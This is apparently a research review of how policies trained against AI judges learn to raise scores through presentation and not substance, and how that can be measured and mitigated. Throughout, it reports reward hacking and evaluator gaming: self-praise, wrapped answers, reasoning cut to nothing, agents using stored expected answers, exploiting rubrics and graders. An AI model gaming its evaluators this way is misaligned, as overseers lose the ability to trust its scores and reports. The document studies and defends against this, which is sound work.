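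The judge, which has 26 billion parameters, reads two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. On RM-Bench, a test of judges, it scored 90.8, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Its lead was widest on the hard questions, where the answer with worse substance has the more appealing style (86.4 against 77.4). By this measure, it should have been unusually resistant to style. But it had learned from another AI model's preferences, and nobody had checked it against people's preferences in Indian languages.

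Raj and colleagues dealt with order bias by placing the policy's 16 answers to each prompt in a ring and having the judge compare only neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair, and each answer comes first once and second once. If the judge always chose the first answer, every answer would win once and lose once, so the bias would have no effect on training. However, an answer's score depends partly on which two neighbours it gets.

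The judge never saw the policy's private reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted. The developers tried a bonus for the shortest reasoning, which cut the average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A target length, with penalties for going over or under it, still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. In the end, they penalized only reasoning that went over a generous limit.

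They also stopped early to limit drift, using the policy from step 20 even though another version scored higher with the judge. The step 20 policy had gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Answers on both benchmarks can be checked without an AI judge, so the training did bring real improvements.

However, the policy lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short phrase from a passage. It still gave the right phrase about as often as before, but wrapped it in a sentence. These tests measure how closely the words of a reply match the expected answer:

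> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer is two words long. A reply with only those words scores 1. A 12-word sentence that includes them has a recall of 1, because nothing is missing, but a precision of only 2/12, so it scores about 0.29.

Here, training against a judge changed the presentation of the answers but left their substance largely intact. The judge may have scored full sentences higher, but no comparison of answers with the same content confirms this.

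The damage to translation was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the policy used the right script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead of translating it. Stopping training early did not prevent any of these losses, and later versions had them too.

The judge may not be the only cause, because the reward also included terms for script, repetition and the length of the reasoning, and Raj and colleagues did not test each one separately. A model's behavior can also get worse during training without an AI judge. The company's released model was trained only with rewards that a program could check, none of which required an answer in the requested language. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

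The wrapping habit seems separable from the new skills. Using only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Raj and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the word probabilities of its version from before the judge training. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks, while the policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gain in programming.

### A prompt optimizer and its judge

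A system can drift towards what its judge rewards even when nobody changes a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated loops that improve AI agents for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. An AI optimizer rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score well.

In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations of contract flaws with those of human reviewers. The optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation used vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding flaws.

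In this example the judge rewarded wording, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each set of cases that Wahi describes as graded this way had at most 19 cases. No single set that small could produce both percentages, so the two figures probably come from different or combined sets. Many of the other failures Wahi lists have little to do with persuasion. For example, agents scored 100% on one test when they found stored copies of the expected answers, and 68.1% when they had no access to them.

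Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The judge tended to reward tidy code and overlook serious defects. In one case, a program would eventually run out of memory and crash, but the judge praised its conventional names and rated its robustness 4, while a human expert rated it 1.

Over six rounds, Wahi revised the judge's instructions and compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code repositories:

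| Round | Change | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caps on scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Caps on scores for leaks in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Changing the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 made almost no difference. Having the judge write an explanation before giving a score helped, but the final judge matched only three more ratings than the original. These results are suggestive at best, because Wahi ran each version once and all the models came from one family.

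The reference ratings are also less reliable than they appear, because engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories and an AI model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The judge matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but on only 16 of the other 39 (28 of 54 overall). A developer who looked only at the tuning set would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

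### Which problems developers report

Developers choose what to publish, and it isn't clear which way this skews the evidence. A company may not want to publicize flaws in its product, while someone writing about the failures of AI judges will tend to collect striking ones. Wahi found the listed failures while pursuing other goals, and warns against drawing conclusions from how often each type appears.

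Developers are also more likely to investigate when something is visibly wrong, such as a translation in the wrong language or an implausibly perfect score. A policy that raises its score through presentation alone produces no such visible sign, so the small number of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

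## How to measure the ability

A judge's scores can rise during training because the content of the answers improves, because their presentation suits the judge better, or both. Separating the two requires a test that keeps the content fixed while the presentation changes. Training experiments have rarely included such a test, but other studies supply most of the methods for one.

### A paired test

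The experimenters start with a few hundred finished answers, some sound and some with known errors. The model rewrites every answer once before training and once after, without changing the answer's claims, reasoning steps, evidence or conclusion. The judge scores both rewrites without being told which came from the trained model. The score gain at fixed content is the average increase in score from the before-training rewrite to the after-training rewrite, counting only pairs whose content matches.

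*EST-PRM* (2026) uses a related design to test judges that score each step of a solution. It varies the structure of the reasoning while holding the correctness of the final answer constant. This is a looser control, since the reasoning steps are also part of the answer's substance.

Scores from the training judge can't show what kind of skill the policy has learned, so judges it never trained against and, where possible, people should also evaluate the same pairs.

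| Training judge's score | Unseen judges' scores | People's ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | The policy has learned a quirk of one judge |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | The judges share a bias |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The new presentation helps readers, or it sways them too |

An answer key helps with the last case. If people accept more of the wrong answers in the new presentation, the presentation is misleading them, however much they like it. The key also shows how much the skill would hurt oversight. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, a lower Matthews correlation coefficient on the trained policy's rewrites means right and wrong answers have become harder for the judge to tell apart.

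### Splitting a gain into content and presentation

In an ordinary training run, the policy writes its own answers, so the content changes too. The experimenters can then have a separate model put the trained policy's answers into neutral wording and score them again. Take some invented figures. The original answers score 6.0 on average, the trained policy's answers score 7.2, and the trained policy's content in neutral wording scores 6.3:

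> gain from content = 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3
>
> gain from presentation = 7.2 − 6.3 = 0.9

Presentation accounts for three quarters of the total gain of 1.2 points.

This split is right only if the original answers would still score 6.0 in neutral wording. Rewriters tend to change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with an earlier generation of models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites shows that the opening letter had no effect on the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it was worth two points.

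The original answers should therefore go through the same neutral rewriter. Suppose this raises their score from 6.0 to 6.2. The content gain is then only 0.1 points. Presentation accounts for the other 1.1, because the original wording lowered the score by 0.2 points and the trained wording raises it by 0.9.

Reber and colleagues prove that their correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, if the rewriter garbles heavily formatted answers more than plain ones, the experimenters will overestimate the gain from presentation.

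### How many pairs the test needs

Because the test compares two versions of each answer, differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of pairs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, it becomes:

> pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ (gain to detect)²

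SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If it is 1.5 points (also an invented figure), detecting the content gain of 0.3 requires 7.84 × 2.25 ÷ 0.09 = 196 pairs, and detecting the presentation gain of 0.9 requires about 22. With 196 pairs, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.09 to 0.51 for content and from 0.69 to 1.11 for presentation.

Scoring each version several times and averaging the scores reduces the judge's noise. If noise contributes 1.0 of the total variance of 2.25, scoring everything four times cuts its contribution to 0.25, and the test then needs about 131 pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than experimenters could otherwise detect.

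Several answers to the same prompt do not count as independent pairs. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, not individual paraphrases.

That paper builds on a design with several other safeguards that would suit this test. A null test could compare two sets of rewrites by the same untrained policy, which should show no gain. A positive control could use a change in presentation already known to change the judge's score. The experimenters should also decide beforehand which gains are too small to matter, such as any within 0.2 points of zero. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean the test was too small, so they can rule out a meaningful gain only if the whole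 confidence interval lies within those limits.

### Checking that the content stayed fixed

A rewrite can drop a caveat or add a reason without anyone noticing. To catch this, the experimenters split the original answer and the rewrite into individual claims and steps, then match them in both directions. Suppose the original makes 10 claims, the rewrite makes 12, and 9 match. Checking only for the original's claims in the rewrite gives 90% and misses the three additions. Checking for the rewrite's claims in the original gives 75%, because the additions have no match.

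*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses a model to list the key points of a web page and count how many the rewritten page supports or contradicts. This method suits long texts better than some automated measures of similarity, but it checks only the original page's points, so a rewrite could add any number of new claims without lowering its score.

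Matching claims must also have the same scope and strength. Otherwise, a rewrite that drops a hedge would pass.

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 break small models' mathematical solutions into "informational atoms", such as definitions, intermediate equations and trial guesses. GPT-5.2 then rated from 1 to 5 how well rewritten solutions preserved these atoms, penalising both omissions and additions. Its own rewrites averaged 4.26, although it was told to change as little as possible. Some changes were legitimate, because it also had to repair gaps in the reasoning. Under different instructions that stressed keeping the original style, it averaged 4.07, while a Qwen model averaged 4.77. Many of these rewrites would fail a strict test of whether the content stayed the same, so experimenters can't assume a rewriter has followed its instructions.

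Qian and colleagues had earlier compared the texts' embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, but they thought this was too weak to be their main evidence. An embedding may barely change when a rewrite removes a single "not".

Final answers are easier to check. In mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a program can compare them and reject any pair in which they differ.

Rejecting pairs can distort the result. If the trained policy often changes the content, the remaining pairs may be those in which it had the least to gain. The experimenters should therefore report how many of each policy's rewrites fail the check.

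People should then audit a random sample by hand, without knowing which policy wrote which version. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally tolerated reordered sentences and synonyms but strongly penalised small changes to the facts and unsupported inferences. The researchers used hand-labelled rewrites to calibrate their AI judge.

An audit also gives an upper bound on how much of the gain could come from undetected changes in content. If the auditors find no changes in 60 random pairs, content probably changed in fewer than 5% of all pairs. Even if each undetected change raised the score by two points, they would add at most 0.1 points to the average, compared with the example's presentation gain of 0.9.

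### Why another AI judge is a weak check

A stronger AI judge may share the training judge's errors, so it is risky to rely on one alone for the content check or for deciding whether a gain is real. In the main set of ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, yet the set was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

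Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models like those Lukassen and colleagues tested. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. It recommends calibrating every pairing of model and judge against known answers.

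An AI content checker may also miss overstated claims. The judges Chen and colleagues tested often failed to react when an edit made a scientific claim more certain than the evidence allowed, and a policy trained to persuade is quite likely to make such edits. An AI checker can still do most of the matching, as long as researchers measure its error rate against human checks or answer keys.

### Ease as a curve

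To measure how easily a policy learns to sway a judge, experimenters can plot its score gain at fixed content against the amount of training. The size of the gain isn't enough on its own, because a gain of 0.9 points after 20 training steps is more worrying than the same gain after 2,000. Experimenters can also compare the curves of policies with different starting skills.

The experimenters should plot the gain against two measures of training effort, the number of training steps and the number of judge queries, because two runs with the same number of steps can differ sevenfold in queries. With eight answers per prompt, for example, scoring each answer takes eight queries, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

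Starting skill includes how often the policy already uses the presentation that the judge favours, and how well it can produce it on request. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses starting frequency to predict how behaviours will change during GRPO:

> growth per batch = learning constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

Growth means the increase in the behaviour's log-weight, and an answer's advantage is its rescaled score relative to its group. The developers fitted the learning constant to a single run and found that frequency and advantage together predicted later behaviour better than frequency alone. Like the exposure score of Lyu and colleagues, this method lets experimenters estimate part of the curve before training.

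The estimate will be less reliable for rare styles. In the simulated world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a policy learned a new action only if enough groups of attempts were likely to include a success that used it. Near that threshold, whether the policy learned the action depended on luck, and a single run could mislead in either direction. An ease curve therefore needs several runs with different random seeds. The paper's fitted formula also failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a curve from small policies to large ones.

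### Ability and tendency

A policy may be able to sway its judge even if it doesn't learn to in ordinary training. Experimenters measure this ability by rewarding the policy for raising the judge's score on answers whose content must stay the same. To measure the policy's tendency to sway the judge, they train it in the ordinary way, then use neutral rewriting to see how much of the gain in score came from presentation.

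If deliberate training produced a large gain and ordinary training produced almost none, that would suggest there were easier ways for the policy to raise its score in ordinary training. Ordinary training could produce a larger gain if the tasks became harder. A small gain under deliberate training is more reassuring, but only for the judge, policy and amount of training that the experimenters tried.

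A style can spread during training because it accompanies good answers, as Soubki and colleagues showed, so a change in style alone doesn't show a tendency to sway the judge. To account for this, experimenters can train a control policy on an answer key and compare its presentation gain with that of the policy trained on the judge.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests that models can have considerable ability to exploit an evaluator even when they show little tendency to do so. It gives models a programming task and a solution, then asks separately whether the solution is correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Models were better at predicting the evaluator after instruction and preference tuning, even where the tuning had partly suppressed open cheating. This is indirect evidence, because the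 solutions' content could vary and predicting an evaluator's mistakes does not require skill at presentation.

### The self-internalization gap

The paired test takes too many resources to run at every checkpoint of a long training run. Two tools that need fewer resources can help developers decide when to run it. The evidence for both tools is indirect, because the policies studied could change the content of their answers.

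Mahmoud and colleagues developed the self-internalization gap for training with rubrics. Their exploitation rate requires three strong judges to grade every criterion again, while the gap needs only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then use the same policy to calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

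> gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it has the rubric. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing while the judge's score keeps rising, the policy is probably raising the score in some other way.

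This works only if the answers written with the rubric remain good. In the runs with the weak judge, the reference panel gave them average scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science, far higher than it gave the policy's ordinary answers.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two curves that rise and level off together will be strongly correlated. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked together for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters and 75 steps apart for the one with 32 billion.

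In those medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak, so both losses were small. Answer length doesn't explain why the gap worked better, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The tool needs a rubric and access to the policy's probabilities, and it can't detect a poor rubric. In medicine with the strong judge, for example, the gap kept closing even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested each configuration only once, against a panel of AI models.

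Changes in presentation may not show up in the gap either. If the policy adds the same self-praise with and without the rubric, those words are about equally probable in both cases, so they barely affect the gap.

### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that uses records developers normally have (the step number, prompt, answer, score and rubric) to estimate when hacking began. It has no access to the clean score or the planted bonus. It has tools for reading samples, checking for common tricks, running calculations and tracking hypotheses.

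The agent usually begins by comparing early and late answers to guess which feature the policy has learned to exploit. It then measures how common that feature is at different steps and looks more closely at the period when it spreads. Finally, it reports a step and the evidence for it, or finishes without an alert if no hypothesis is supported.

The table shows its estimates for the six runs in which the policy learned to collect the bonus. The general coding agent used the same Qwen model without the specialised tools. The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

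| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing phrases | 68 | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part structure | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | Missed |
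| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The log-reading agent's errors add up to 120 steps, compared with 198 for the general coding agent. Most of the log-reading agent's error comes from the three-part structure, which spread so gradually that any single onset step is debatable. The fixed monitor missed half the runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. In repeated trials on four of the runs, the log-reading agent's estimates had a standard deviation of about eight steps. Each trial cost about five cents.

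The agent was better at finding when the hacking began than at explaining it. A version using another Qwen model located the start of self-praise in the medical run to within one step but wrongly described the trick as a formatting template. The agent also has to examine checkpoints from the middle of the run. In a development trial, a version using a third model compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the start at step 631 instead of 116.

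All six runs contained hacking, so the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had a single planted feature that was visible in the text and earned a large bonus. Several weaker biases acting together would be harder to find, and Wang and colleagues left that case for later work.

Developers may also be unable to distinguish hacking from the spread of a feature that merely accompanies good work using logs alone. They could find out by running the paired test on checkpoints from before and after the step the agent reports.

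## Mitigations and how they were tested

Developers who find that a policy has learned to sway its judge can rewrite the answers before the judge reads them, or change the judge, the rubric, or the training objective. Many published tests of these mitigations only measure how well a judge scores a fixed collection of answers. The tests that also train a policy give indirect evidence, because the content of the policy's answers could change too. Tests of rewriting come closest to keeping content fixed, but the ones described here did not train a policy.

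### Rewriting the answer before judging

If a judge reacts to style, another model can rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before the judge sees it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on AI systems that decide what remedy to offer for a consumer's complaint about a financial company. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, to suit writers of different ages, places, education and social status, and were told to keep every fact.

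GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, was slightly more generous toward complaints whose writing style suggested a college education. On a scale from 0 for no action to 2 for a payment, the gap was 0.031. When the model first rewrote every complaint in plain, polite, chronological prose, this gap fell to 0.002, and the gap between styles of high and low social status fell from 0.024 to 0.003. The model still responded to relevant facts, such as a documented error by the bank, about 99% as strongly as before.

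The same rewriting reversed the preferences of Jev, a decision model, instead of removing them. Before the rewriting, Jev favoured the older style by 0.015 and the college-educated style by 0.008. Afterwards, it favoured the younger style by 0.012 and the less educated style by 0.007. The rewriting also left traces of the original style. The assumed writer explained 72% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint before the rewriting and 32% afterwards.

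For training, even a 94% reduction in a bias may not be enough. Suppose rewriting cuts a one-point bonus for some style to 0.06 points. By the formula for the optimum, a style that starts in 10% of answers would end in about 13% with β = 0.2, compared with 94% without rewriting. But with β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in training, it would still reach about 69%. A policy could also learn any features of style that the rewriting doesn't remove.

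Rewriting can also reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had one model rewrite both of the compared answers in the same style, which was attractive or humorous rather than neutral. The measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it rose again when the rewrites removed differences in style more completely. Mahbub and Feng suggest that judges can recognise their own answers at several levels of meaning. If so, no rewrite could hide which model wrote an answer without changing its content.

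Rewriting can also lose or add information. Two outside models compared 150 of Priest's neutral rewrites with the originals. At least one model reported a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewrites, but both did in only 0.2%. A rewriter might fill a gap in a proof, which would give the policy credit for a step it never wrote, or remove hedges that the reader needs. The method also takes an extra model call for every answer.

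Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to show the judge less. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes a training run in which the judge received only external tool results and the policy's final summary, and rated three factual qualities. All the methods compared used this arrangement, so the results can't show how much it helped.

### Changing the judge

Soumik compared nine ways to make judges more reliable. In one of the best, the judge reasoned step by step and scored the answers on five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Wahi repeatedly revised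 the rubric for a judge that evaluates code, but gained little.

Higher agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is less biased, since people may share the bias. Soumik did not train a policy against any of the improved judges.

Panels of judges help with errors that only one judge makes, but they can make a shared bias easier to learn, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. The judge in the earlier example, with its half-point bonus for an assured tone, prefers the assured answer about 64% of the time. The average of three such judges with independent noise prefers it about 73% of the time.

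Eisenstein and colleagues tested a panel of reward models in 2024, according to a survey of mitigations by Lamparth and colleagues. Best-of-n selection with the panel produced better answers than with a single reward model, as rated by a separate AI judge. But tricks that worked on every member, such as writing longer summaries, persisted. Newer judges also share many errors. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Another option is a single stronger judge, but the one Mahmoud and colleagues tested made the same kinds of error as their weak judge, though less often.

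Developers can also retrain the judge. *FairJudge* (2026) aims to train a judge to disregard the order, length and formatting of answers. Its last training stage uses GRPO to reward judgments that stay consistent across evaluation settings. Chen and colleagues' warning applies here, because a judge can become more stable by ignoring changes of any kind. The training therefore also needs edits that should change the verdict.

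Two methods in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues were also tested by training policies against the retrained judges. Liu and colleagues (2025) added answers from other prompts to a judge's training data. These answers can be well written but don't address the question, so the judge learns not to reward style alone. The resulting policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained against the original judge. However, the judge's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained a judge on deliberately altered pairs of answers, and their policy's win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Both gains are large, but an AI judge measured them, and each comes from a single starting policy.

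Developers can correct a judge's scores instead of retraining it. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve that predicts a reward model's score from an answer's length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the reward models, the correction turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones.

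A likely reason is that the curve attributes to length any difference between prompts that correlates with it. On school mathematics, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's chosen answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A method from Fein and colleagues (2026) did better by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. It finds a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes the two, then removes that pattern. On the general prompts, the answers picked after this correction won 51.5 to 54.4% of comparisons against the original picks for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth.

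### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A rubric that stays the same throughout training lets a policy settle on a template that satisfies the easy criteria. Yang and colleagues designed Rubric Dropout to make this harder:

1. For each prompt, the training program randomly picks a share of the criteria to ignore, usually 30% or 50%, but keeps at least three.
2. The judge grades every answer on the full rubric in one call, as usual.
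3. The reward is the points earned on the kept criteria divided by the points available on them.
4. The program picks a new subset the next time the prompt comes up.

All answers to a prompt share the same subset, because GRPO would otherwise compare answers scored on different criteria. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a trick still earns a reward. Dropout also adds noise, especially to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each beat their group by three points, one through a single criterion and the other through three criteria worth a point each. If the program ignores each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first lead and about 0.87 for the second. The model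 might therefore learn single-criterion tricks more slowly, although Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition and not an established explanation.

This also suggests that dropout would do little if an assured tone makes a judge more lenient on every criterion, because the higher scores would look like broad improvement.

The table shows the reference judge's average score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

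| Policy and field | Full rubric | 30% ignored | 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing because they appear at every model size, but the gains in medicine could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations only once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with 50% of the criteria ignored, it scored 23.1, no better than training with the full rubric.

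The same uncertainty affects the comparison with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most. POW3R scored 27.0 in medicine with the 8B policy, 1.2 points below the full rubric.

Dropout, which ignores some of the rubric's criteria, slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In science, the 8B policy's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria ignored. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer with a reference judge would do better to stop training at the peak. Dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when quality has peaked.

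A variant called Block Dropout handles repeated criteria by grouping those with similar wording and ignoring or keeping the whole group. With ordinary dropout at 50%, the program ignores each criterion independently, so if three criteria state the same requirement, it ignores all three only 12.5% of the time. Reference scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout at 50%. The largest gain was again for the 4B medical policy, but it shrinks to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are included.

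The evidence is indirect. The 8B science policy improved most clearly on criteria for substance, such as comparisons and limitations, so the content of its answers had changed.

Another way to protect a rubric is to make the judge quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when a requested derivation was missing. To measure how much these claims had inflated the scores, the researchers had a judge regrade the answers and quote the text that supported each mark. This method targets a purely presentational trick, but they used it to check scores, not as a reward.

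### Repairing the rubric before training

Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method starts from a rubric that a language model drafts for each prompt. An attacking agent writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, and a judge without access to the rubric confirms that the answer is seriously flawed. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the poor answer now loses points and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

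The first test used nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the strongest rival method. When the model only described possible flaws, without writing a flawed answer, the figure was 71.7%. The improvement did not come from much longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

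The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies on 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard after the benchmark's correction for style. The Qwen2.5 policies date from 2024.

| Policy | Untrained | First-draft rubrics | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.6% | 28.1% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% |
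| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 75.6% |

The improvements are consistent but small, and this was a weak test of resistance to reward hacking. Training lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), whereas the reference score in the medical runs of Yang and colleagues peaked at around step 240. GPT-4.1 also scored the benchmark, and it may share errors with GPT-4.1 mini.

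RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each prompt, although developers only have to run them once. All its agents run on the same model, so they may miss the same flaw. A better rubric also can't correct a judge that gives too much credit for style under a well-written criterion.

### Penalties in the training objective

Developers can penalize a known fault directly. Word limits stopped Kenton and colleagues' critics from winning through sheer length, and a penalty more than halved the forbidden strategies of Wei and colleagues' prosecutors. But a penalty can also cause damage elsewhere, as Lamparth and colleagues showed with a simple penalty on length:

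> reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

The tests used Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model, trained for 600 GRPO steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting was run four times.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
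| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up. But at λ = 8 the policy got far fewer open questions right and was more confident in its answers, and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Training without the penalty did not cause this damage, so the penalty must have. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

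Lamparth and colleagues explain this as training pressure shifting from length to confidence. Hedging makes answers longer, and earlier studies found that reward models score confident answers higher. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. The gap grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than it is for any particular mechanism. It is also indirect evidence about presentation, because the answers themselves got worse.

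A stronger KL penalty discourages all changes to a model, including useful ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of answers. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the exploitation but also held accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, eliminating most of the benefit of training.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a more selective approach that splits the reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking. Developers can then drop the second part, subtract it as a penalty, or cap it. All three options depend on an accurate split.

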